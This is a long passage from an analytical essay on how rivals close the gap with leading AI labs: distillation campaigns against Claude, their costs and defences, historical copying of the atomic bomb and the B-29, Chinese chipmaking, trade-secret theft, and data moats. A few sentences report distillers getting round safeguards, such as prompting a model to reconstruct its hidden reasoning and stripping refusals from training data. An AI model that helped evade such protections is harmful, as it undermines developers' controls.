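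DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure, which is harder to reconcile with the word "core". CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 each. At that average, DeepSeek's share would be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1 on examples, whereas developers pre-train frontier models on trillions. CNAS's argument that each of the three companies got far more than R1's whole fine-tuning set would be true only if they had split the tokens evenly, which they did not.

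Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* finds the DeepSeek samples so few that they probably served a small experiment or gave an internal model its starting point. Lambert still considers distillation a key step in teaching a model to reason, because a modest number of good examples can set the pattern for later training. So the agencies could be right about its importance even if the volume is small. DeepSeek may also have taken much more from OpenAI, whose models Anthropic cannot monitor. But the agencies base their conclusion that distillation is the core of the strategy on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and the only public count for DeepSeek is low.

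The history of the gap is inconclusive. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the leading Chinese model was about 26 points behind the leading American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025, and about 9 points behind in November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore happened before or around the time the agencies say the campaigns began. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, but the agencies offer no evidence of it.

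People close to the dispute also disagree about why the gap has narrowed. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

### What a student learns from its teacher

Early experiments suggested that distillation produced only superficial copies. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The resulting models impressed human raters, but they had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style. Their factual accuracy and problem-solving hardly improved, and increasing the training data from 25 million to 150 million tokens made almost no difference. Starting from a better base model helped much more.

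Reasoning models can give a copier more to learn from than earlier models did, because their answers can include the steps that led to a solution. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compares two ways of training the same Qwen model, which has 32 billion parameters. One version, trained by reinforcement learning on problems without a teacher, solved 47% of the questions in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. The other, trained only on about 800,000 text examples that DeepSeek had prepared largely with R1, solved 72.6%. R1 itself solved 79.8%, so training on text alone was enough to transfer most of its advantage on this test. However, DeepSeek owned R1 and could see all its reasoning, which customers of a closed model usually cannot.

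Careful selection can matter more than volume. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, then picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. A student model trained on those 1,000 solved 15 of the 30 AIME questions, up from 8 before training. Training on all 59,000 raised the score only to 16, and training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 11. Small differences on a 30-question test may be luck, but the result suggests that limiting the number of queries is a weak defence against someone who knows which ones to ask.

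Students can also learn to act as agents, which use tools over many steps. In *SWE-smith* (2025), John Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 recordings of stronger models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repairing software. The student solved 40% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, well below its main teacher's score.

A model trained on another model's answers sometimes outscores it on some tests. Microsoft trained Phi-4 (2024), a small model with 14 billion parameters, partly on material from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phi-4 scored 56% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, against GPT-4o's 51%. But on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Phi-4 scored 3% and GPT-4o 39%. A small model can learn problem-solving methods from examples, but it has less room for facts and learns only those that appear in the answers.

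Filtering helps explain how a student can do better than its teacher. Suppose the teacher solves a hard problem in 40% of attempts. If the student's developer asks eight times, the chance of getting at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%. A student trained only on the correct solutions learns from data that is more accurate than the teacher's usual answers. But if the teacher never solves a problem, filtering leaves no correct solutions to train on, and the developer has to find one by other means, such as reinforcement learning.

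A company that distils American models can also do its own research, starting from what it copied and going further. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has claimed that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, which would be roughly true of a company that did nothing else.

None of these experiments measures how much the alleged campaigns helped frontier models. CNAS explains that measuring this would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American models' answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also don't have the base model or the data.

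### What the answers cost

Distillation is cheap compared with developing a frontier model. If each of Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges produced 4,000 tokens of output at $25 per million tokens, the bill would be

28.8 million × 4,000 × $25 / 1 million = $2.88 million.

The length and price are assumptions. With Lambert's 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the same number of exchanges would cost $6.8 million to $18 million. This range is probably too high, because his figures may include the prompts, and developers charge less for reading text than for writing it. The agencies also allege that Chinese companies save money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. Even $18 million is a small part of the cost of building a leading system from scratch.

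Training on the answers doesn't need many chips either. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token. A student that uses 30 billion parameters for each token would need about 2 × 10²² operations to train once on the 115 billion tokens in the first calculation. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 14,400 hours, so 750 of them, roughly the November rule's threshold for rented chips, would take less than a day. A student ten times as large would take about eight days. Reinforcement learning afterwards and serving the finished model to customers could each require much more computation.

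The teacher's owner also provides the chips that generate the answers, so the student's developer can use more of its own chips for other work. Anthropic argues that chip controls still limit distillation, since a developer needs advanced chips to use the answers at scale. The calculation suggests that building the base model and reinforcement learning depend more on advanced chips than fine-tuning does.

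The low price weakens one of CNAS's arguments. CNAS reasons that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't run such campaigns unless they paid off. But a company that spends $300 million on a model could justify a $3 million campaign if it expected the answers to save even 1% of that. The campaigns are good evidence that distillation is worth a few million dollars, but they fall well short of showing that Chinese developers depend on it.

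### Resellers and the trade in conversation logs

Users in China get around Anthropic's restrictions through resellers known as transfer stations, which forward requests through servers abroad, often in Hong Kong or Singapore. Many of their customers just want help with programming or translation. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed over 50,000 transactions. CloseAI, a large transfer station, lists the cost of banned accounts as an ordinary operating expense.

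Some transfer stations can read everything that passes through them. An operator that stores each question with its answer collects real conversations at no extra cost and could sell them to a developer as training data. The buyer would not need an account with the American company and would not appear in its records. Conversations about many unrelated subjects are less useful than answers to carefully chosen prompts, but they show what real users want. SCSP cautions that a transfer station's existence does not prove that all its customers are distilling models, and the published counts do not measure how many tokens reach developers through resold logs.

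### Defences and their cost to honest users

Developers can start by checking who their customers are. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers had exploited these routes most often. Stricter checks also burden genuine students and small companies, who may lack the paperwork of a large firm. A transfer station can still get around the checks by buying accounts that other people opened with real documents.

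Developers try to detect copying by looking for unusual behaviour. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists several signs from the advisory, such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately. But a single account may look innocent. Accounts in Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic has recognised such campaigns when similar prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The developer may not see this pattern if the requests come through Amazon's cloud service, because Amazon promises customers not to share their inputs with model providers.

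Even an accurate detector can flag many honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones run by distillers, and the detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It flags 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 100,000 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts are honest. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever distillers are a small minority.

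Many American developers also hide the model's reasoning and show only the final answer. This deprives a student model of the part it would learn most from, but it also makes it harder for honest users to see where an answer went wrong. Distillers have looked for ways around this. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. That reasoning may differ from how Claude actually reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from it.

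The agencies also recommend making the answers less useful to suspected distillers. A developer can shorten the reasoning, vary the style or quietly send the requests to a weaker model. It can also add random noise to the output, which makes copying harder but reduces accuracy. The agencies advise developers not to tell the suspected distillers, although they want safety researchers and outside evaluators to know when a model's behaviour changes. Secrecy stops distillers from adapting, but a hospital or engineering firm flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. Blocking an account is more honest in this respect, since the customer knows they have lost access and can complain.

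### Why copying can continue

Competitors can keep distilling a leading lab's models because the lab has to keep answering questions to stay in business. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Closing accounts slows such a campaign but rarely ends it. For example, one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

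In the earlier model of copying, the delay *d* limits the rival's lag. For distillation, *d* runs from the day the leader offers a model to the day the rival finishes a student with comparable skills. Collecting answers may take days or weeks, but filtering, further training and testing take longer, and the student may need a stronger base model. The defences can add to *d* by making each useful answer slower and more expensive to obtain. They can therefore help a leader preserve its lead even if some distillers always get through.

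A developer can limit distillation by keeping a model to itself or to trusted partners, which leaves rivals few answers to learn from, but it then gives up most of the revenue. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that restricting the best models would probably not change much, because not every Chinese laboratory relies on distillation. It predicts that permanently losing access would be a temporary setback, and that independent laboratories would suffer most because they lack the data of a company such as ByteDance or Xiaomi.

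A leader that wants to keep a dangerous skill from spreading can withhold examples of it. If classifiers block Fable 5 from writing exploits, a distiller cannot easily collect exploits to train on. But the distiller can still collect ordinary code, and a student that becomes a much better programmer may also become better at finding and exploiting flaws. The student doesn't have to inherit the teacher's safeguards either, since the distiller can leave refusals out of the training data.

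Once a student's developer publishes its weights, other companies can distil that model without querying the original teacher. The teacher's American developer can no longer see or block this copying, and the copiers can get full token probabilities from the published model as well as text.

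## Stolen know-how and copied hardware

A rival that steals a design, a set of files or a working machine still has to build something from it. How long that takes depends on the rival's existing equipment and skills, and on how much of their knowledge the original makers wrote down.

### Why stolen designs may not be enough

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that the best weapons have become harder to imitate over the past 150 years, even though spying and global trade have made information easier to get.

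Their argument starts from complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Any part may interfere with any other. Because *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, a thousand times as many parts means about a million times as many pairs. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

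To copy a more complex product, an imitator needs more of what economists call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test sites, trained workers and past experience that let it use outside knowledge. During the First World War, car makers could switch to making aircraft engines with the tools they already had, but making modern weapons takes far more specialised skills. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

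According to Gilli and Gilli, the Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. The Soviet Union overcame this obstacle after a Toshiba subsidiary sold it better machines in the early 1980s, in breach of Western export rules.

The last premise concerns tacit knowledge. An experienced engineer may recognise which of two designs will be easier to manufacture without being able to explain why. People pass on such knowledge mainly by working together, so an imitator can't get everything it needs from documents alone. Gilli and Gilli conclude that copying now saves less time and money than it once did, and that a copy may be out of date before it is ready.

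They test this on two cases. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed about twelve years later. Even then, Chinese industry lagged in stealth, engines and aerospace software, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

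Two cases can't show that complexity made the difference. Germany was already a leading industrial power in 1906, while China was still fairly poor when it began working on stealth in the 1990s. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) also argues that many important military technologies are much easier to master than a stealth fighter.

### How AI differs from a fighter aircraft

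Large programs take more work to write than small ones but are no harder to copy. Someone who steals an engine drawing still has to build the engine, whereas a stolen training program can run as soon as the thief has suitable chips and data. The program may still need a lot of adaptation. For example, code written for Google's own chips won't run efficiently on Nvidia's without changes.

A rival can also get tacit knowledge by hiring the engineers who have it, which is usually legal and may be cheaper than spying.

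AI can help reconstruct what the documents leave out. A capable model can read thousands of files of poorly documented code, work out what they do and run experiments to find missing settings. In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), AI agents tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent scored 21%, and models have improved greatly since. AI help is most useful where a computer can test a guess in minutes or hours, and less useful in chipmaking, where engineers may wait months to learn whether a change worked.

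### The atomic bomb and the Tu-4

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Klaus Fuchs and other spies had described the American plutonium bomb in detail, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) cites estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help. This implies that spying saved about two or three years, though some historians think it saved less.

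The stolen design spared Soviet scientists some dead ends, but they still had to produce the plutonium, and their first production reactor didn't start until June 1948. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, recalled the project's scientific director saying that uranium seized in Germany had saved about a year. If so, the uranium saved a third to a half as much time as the espionage did.

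Soviet engineers copied the B-29 bomber from the aircraft itself. In 1944, three of these American planes made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East and a fourth crashed. In June 1945, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union cancelled a bomber that Andrei Tupolev was designing and ordered an exact copy of the B-29 within two years. Workers at 900 factories and institutes measured about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 drawings, according to CBS News.

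The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after the order. The B-29 had first flown in September 1942, about two years after the US Army ordered prototypes from Boeing. Copying was therefore not much faster than inventing, though the first Tu-4 came off a production line and the first B-29 was a prototype. The main benefit of copying was that Tupolev knew the design would work. According to *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009), without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union would have been unable to deliver its nuclear weapons for many years.

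The Soviet aircraft industry was close enough to the American one to copy the B-29. It had for years built engines under licence from Wright, the maker of the B-29's engines, and had a suitable substitute for them. Soviet mills couldn't roll aluminium to American thicknesses, so engineers had to work out for each part whether a thicker or thinner sheet would do. They still kept the aircraft within 1% of its planned weight. The fire-control system, which aimed the guns remotely with analogue computers, was harder to copy because it needed parts that no Soviet factory had made before.

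Both projects fit the argument about absorptive capacity, since the Soviet Union had excellent physicists, a large aircraft industry and a government willing to commit whole industries to them. They fit the argument about complexity less well, because the B-29 apparently had more parts than Gilli and Gilli give for aircraft of the 1950s, although the two counts may use different definitions.

The copies also stayed useful for a long time. The Tu-4 first flew nearly five years after the B-29 and only seven months before the first American B-47 jet bomber. The United States still led in aircraft, but the Soviet Union now had a plane that could carry an atomic bomb. But if a company took five years to copy an AI model, few customers would want the copy.

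### Copying the machines that make chips

The closest parallel in AI to a stealth fighter is ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* relays that former ASML engineers worked on it under false names, and that one source thought it would have been impossible without them. The team also used parts from older ASML machines, which StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors* reports were available second-hand.

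By October 2026 the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government aims to make one in 2028, while people familiar with the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made with EUV in 2019. If China succeeds in 2030, it will have gone from prototype to working chip in about five years, compared with ASML's 18, but will still be 11 years behind. Experts cited by The Tribune doubt that China can develop a commercially viable machine within the next decade.

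The light source illustrates the difficulty. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, claims that its prototype produces more than 15 watts of EUV light, but a commercial machine needs about 500. For the same amount of light, a 15-watt source must expose a chip layer for about 33 times as long. The real gap is probably larger. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* explains that Langdao appears to measure its light where it is produced, while ASML measures farther along, after some light has been lost.

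China is further along with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses longer-wavelength light. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin) reports that a state-owned company, Aishengna, has begun making them. The company plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

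Some Chinese machines still depend on European parts. UDN's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色* relays a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng, one of the firms behind the DUV effort, uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, possibly bought second-hand. A company that relies on such parts to copy a machine can build a few but will struggle to build hundreds.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make in 2026

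SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, uses DUV machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, a method called multiple patterning. Each pass must line up with the earlier ones. In Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, the lithography expert Chris Mack says three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and four cost more.

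Multiple patterning also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates yields of around 20% for SMIC's two newest processes. If defects fall at random, with *D* of them per square centimetre, the yield for a die (a single piece of silicon) of area *A* is

*Y = e*⁻ᴬᴰ.

Smaller dies are therefore more likely to work. Epoch AI notes that Huawei shrank the two main dies in its best AI chip from about 665 square millimetres each in 2025 to about 400 in 2026. At a hypothetical defect rate of 0.3 per square centimetre, this change would raise the yield from 14% to 30%. But a smaller die has room for less computing power.

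Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, Huawei's AI chip. TSMC takes about three months for similar chips. The longer production time delays sales and means SMIC's engineers learn more slowly from their mistakes.

Memory limits Huawei's output even more than yield does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and that about a third of them will need foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

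| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips are equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to about 23 million. Huawei will probably use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC has more room to expand. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 of those wafers.

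Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's in performance by three to four years until at least 2030. Tacit knowledge accounts for only part of this lag, because SMIC also can't buy EUV machines. No one can say how fast Huawei and SMIC would catch up if they had the same equipment as their rivals.

Skill in using the chips matters too. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

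### Taking methods from an AI company

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). The documents covered Google's AI chips, GPU systems and networking hardware. ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* reports that Ding told Chinese investors he could build a world-class supercomputer.

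On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that the judge sentenced him on 1 September to one day short of a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Such a sentence may not deter someone who expects to found a valuable company.

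The case is weak evidence about how much a rival can rebuild, because the FBI arrested Ding in March 2024, when his company was less than a year old. The documents would also have varied in value, since a description of a Google chip is of little use without a factory that can make it, while advice on managing thousands of chips could help anyone who has them.

AI companies have also accused each other of taking secrets through new employees. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to obtain secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026, a judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but let xAI amend it.

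A company can sue over copied files, but it has much less protection when people use what they have learned. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

### How much of a training recipe one person can carry

The written part of a training recipe can be short. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model describes the network's design, the training stages and many of the settings in about 50 pages. It leaves out the data and much of the code. Those would take up far more space, but a thief could still carry the code on an ordinary drive.

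Some of the most valuable knowledge fits in a sentence, such as which of several approaches works. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining its training in detail. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as the full o1 on several tests. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, and OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek copied answers from its models, but hiding the method evidently did not give OpenAI a long lead.

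Keeping a large training run going is harder to learn from a description. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. A team that needed an hour to recover each time would lose 32% of its training time, compared with 5% if it needed ten minutes. Meta's engineers had automated most of the recovery. When a company does this, it puts some of its tacit knowledge into software that others can steal.

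A simple calculation shows why short secrets spread faster than team skills. Suppose 20 people know a method and each has a 10% chance per year of moving to a particular rival. After *t* years, the chance that at least one has moved is

1 − 0.9²⁰ᵗ.

That is about 50% after four months and 88% after a year. If the rival needs five of the 20 to make the method work, the chance after a year is about 4%. These figures are invented and assume people decide independently. A rival that sets out to hire a whole team can do much better, as the Shenzhen project did with ASML's engineers.

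### How long tacit knowledge protects a lead

The cases suggest that some parts of a lead delay a rival much longer than others. The table gives rough estimates of these delays, assuming a capable, well-funded rival.

| What the rival obtains | What it still needs | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Chips and software to run them | Days or weeks |
| Training code and methods | Data, chips and a successful training run | Months |
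| Designs for advanced chips | A factory with good yields, and memory | Several years |
| Parts of an EUV machine and some of its engineers | A strong light source, precise optics and reliable production | Five years or more |

Tacit knowledge gives the owner of a training method a few months' advantage, about as long as the measured gap between leading models and their followers. The leader can renew this advantage because its engineers learn from each new training run. But a rival can gain the same skills through practice and hiring, so the advantage lasts only while the leader learns faster or keeps its staff.

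Tacit knowledge does little to keep a dangerous capability from someone who has stolen a model's weights, because the weights already contain the results of their makers' skill. By contrast, even after Soviet engineers understood the B-29, the Soviet Union had to build every Tu-4, its copy of the bomber, in a factory.

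## Data from users as a moat

A rival can gain skills by hiring a leading AI developer's engineers, but the developer keeps its users, who continue to produce data. If that data improves the product and the better product attracts more users, the developer has an advantage that a rival cannot simply steal. Economists disagree about how often this happens, and most of the measurements come from search engines, not language models.

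### How the loop works and what breaks it

When a programmer accepts or rejects a coding assistant's suggestion, the assistant's developer can record the choice and use it to train the next version. If the new version makes better suggestions, programmers use it more and produce more training data, a loop called a data network effect.

A rough formula shows why one weak link can break the loop. Suppose that 1% more use yields *a*% more usable data, 1% more data cuts the product's errors by *b*%, and 1% fewer errors bring *c*% more use. Each trip round the loop multiplies a small gain in use by

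*k = abc*.

If *k* is below 1, each round adds less than the previous one, and an initial gain of *g* grows to *g*/(1 − *k*). With invented values of *a* = 1, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 2, *k* is 0.2, so a 10% gain in use grows to only 12.5%. If *b* is instead 0.5, *k* is 1, and every round adds as much as the previous one until something outside the loop stops the growth. If *a*, *b* or *c* is zero, so is *k*. For example, if all new customers forbid the developer to train on their data, their use of the product gives it no usable data.

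### Learning across users and about one user

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of learning. Across-user learning pools everyone's data, as when Google Maps uses many drivers' journeys to predict traffic for all of them. Within-user learning improves the product only for the person who supplied the data, as when a thermostat adapts to one household's habits.

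In one model, customers choose between an incumbent and an entrant in each period. Firm *i*'s product is worth *sᵢ + fᵢ(Nᵢ)* to them, where *sᵢ* is its value without any customer data, *Nᵢ* is the number of periods in which the firm has made sales, and *fᵢ* is the value added by learning from customer data, up to a ceiling. With across-user learning, a firm that wins one period wins every later one, because only its product improves.

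A firm that starts with less data can still win. Suppose the incumbent's product is worth 14 units and cannot improve, while the entrant's is worth 10 but gains 2 with each period of sales, up to 16. If the incumbent sells at cost, the entrant has to sell at 4 units below cost in the first period and 2 below in the second. From the fourth period on, it can earn 2 units per customer. An entrant with patient investors might accept the early losses, although in practice the incumbent could cut its own price below cost to stop the entrant from learning.

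Within-user learning creates a switching cost that grows the longer someone uses the product. Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?* that this helps a firm keep its customers but gives it no advantage in attracting new ones. They think a firm is best protected when it has both within-user and across-user learning. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, used data from Yahoo's search engine and found that the two reinforce each other. The search engine learned more efficiently across users when it had more data about each one.

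Hagiu and Wright also explain why many data advantages are weak or temporary. People choose a television mainly for its picture and size, so a manufacturer gains little by learning what they watch. Speech-recognition programs such as Dragon once had to learn each customer's voice. Newer systems are pre-trained on existing recordings and need little or no training from each customer, and many companies now offer them.

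Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, find a much stronger effect. In their model, user data makes each further product improvement cheaper. This advantage helps the firm with more users attract still more, until the market tips, meaning that one firm dominates it. Hiring away the leader's engineers doesn't reverse this, because the leader keeps the user data.

Their result depends on the assumption that quality has no upper limit. If quality had a limit, the leader would eventually run out of improvements and the follower could catch up. They also find that once a market has tipped, neither firm has much reason to innovate, since the follower knows the leader can match any improvement more cheaply. Such a moat could protect a company's market while slowing its research, which would make it a poor way to stay ahead of a foreign rival with its own customers.

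### The arithmetic of diminishing returns

Suppose a product's error *E* falls with the amount of data *n* as

*E = An*⁻ᵇ,

where *A* is a constant and *b* has the same meaning as in the loop. Ten times the data then cuts the error by 21% if *b* is 0.1 and by 68% if *b* is 0.5. The table shows what this means for a leader with ten times a rival's users, if data grows in proportion to users and the rival's error is 10%. The last two columns show the errors once both firms have 100 times as much data.

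| *b* | Rival now | Leader now | Rival later | Leader later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 7.9% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The leader's error rate is always the same fraction of the rival's, but the gap in percentage points shrinks. At *b* = 0.5, the gap falls from 6.8 points to 0.7, a difference many users would not notice. They would notice it in products where rare errors are dangerous. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, where moving from 99% to 99.99% accuracy can be worth more than all the earlier progress.

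The low exponent may be more accurate for language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reports an exponent of about 0.095 for how prediction error falls as training text increases. User feedback may follow a different curve, but if *b* is about 0.1, halving the error through data alone takes about 1,000 times as much data. A rival with a tenth of the users could then make up the difference by finding a method that cuts its error by a fifth.

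The rival may also have plenty of data in absolute terms. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT's users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. A service a tenth of that size would receive 1.8 billion a week.

Writing for the venture capital firm a16z, Casado and Lauten (2019) made an early case for scepticism in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*. They argued that as a collection grows, useful new data gets more expensive to find and each addition contributes less. In one customer-support chatbot, the collected questions never covered more than about 40% of what customers asked, because so many questions came up only once. They also described a start-up with a handful of engineers that trained on synthetic data, generated by a program, and beat two incumbents with decades of records. They did not name the companies, so outsiders can't check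 the story.

Casado and Lauten wrote about start-ups that sell to businesses, and they allowed for exceptions such as cancer screening, where a somewhat more accurate test may attract much more use. Their chatbot example is dated, since a modern language model can often answer a question that nobody has asked before. If anything, this makes an archive of old questions less valuable.

### What experiments on search engines found

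Search engines are a good place to measure the feedback loop between user data and product quality because each click shows which result a user wanted. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine that closed soon afterwards. Cliqz ran 5,000 queries with the same algorithm but 12 different amounts of data on past searches, from 0.1% of what it had to all of it. For 493 of the queries, people then rated the results from Cliqz, Google and Bing without knowing where they came from.

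For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, the results were much worse and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Each rare query came up only about once a week, but together they made up 74% of the traffic. Cliqz therefore needed more users mainly to learn about rare queries.

User data seems to give a smaller advantage when the competitors are all large companies. *Scale Effects in Web Search* followed queries that were new to two major search engines. When a query received 1,000 to 2,000 clicks over a year, the ranking of its results improved by 2 to 3%, and the improvement was fastest at the start.

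In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's internal records to estimate how much Bing would gain from Google's data. Bing's click-through rate, the share of searches in which users clicked on a result, rose with the logarithm of the number of past queries. They estimate that Google's data would raise this rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their study more speculative than the rest because it needs strong assumptions.

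They also tested whether better results attract more use, in an experiment with 2,354 Americans. They reversed the order of Bing's search results for some of the participants they had paid to try it. Bing's market share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as much as about 9 points. Among Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it, many because it was better than they had expected. Google's large share therefore depends partly on people never having tried Bing, an advantage that is not a data network effect.

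The results from Cliqz and Bing are compatible because Bing was already large enough to handle rare queries fairly well and Cliqz was not. A data moat may therefore keep out a very small entrant but do little to stop the second-largest firm. In frontier AI, the rivals that matter most are usually large companies or states.

Chatbot conversations are like rare search queries in that hardly any two are alike. This could make a large user base more valuable for chatbots than for search engines. But language models generalise well from one wording or problem to another, so they may need fewer examples of each.

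### Coding assistants that learn from use

Some companies already train language models on feedback from daily use. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, handles more than 400 million requests a day with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It trains Tab on which suggestions programmers accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day.

Cursor reported that one new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main gain was fewer unwanted interruptions.

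Cursor also updates Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, as often as every five hours. daily.dev's summary of the results, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reports that users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a coding model that GitHub improved using developers' feedback.

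The companies reported all these figures themselves, and they changed other things besides the amount of data. None ran an experiment like the one at Cliqz, so nobody outside the companies knows how much worse their products would be with a tenth of the users.

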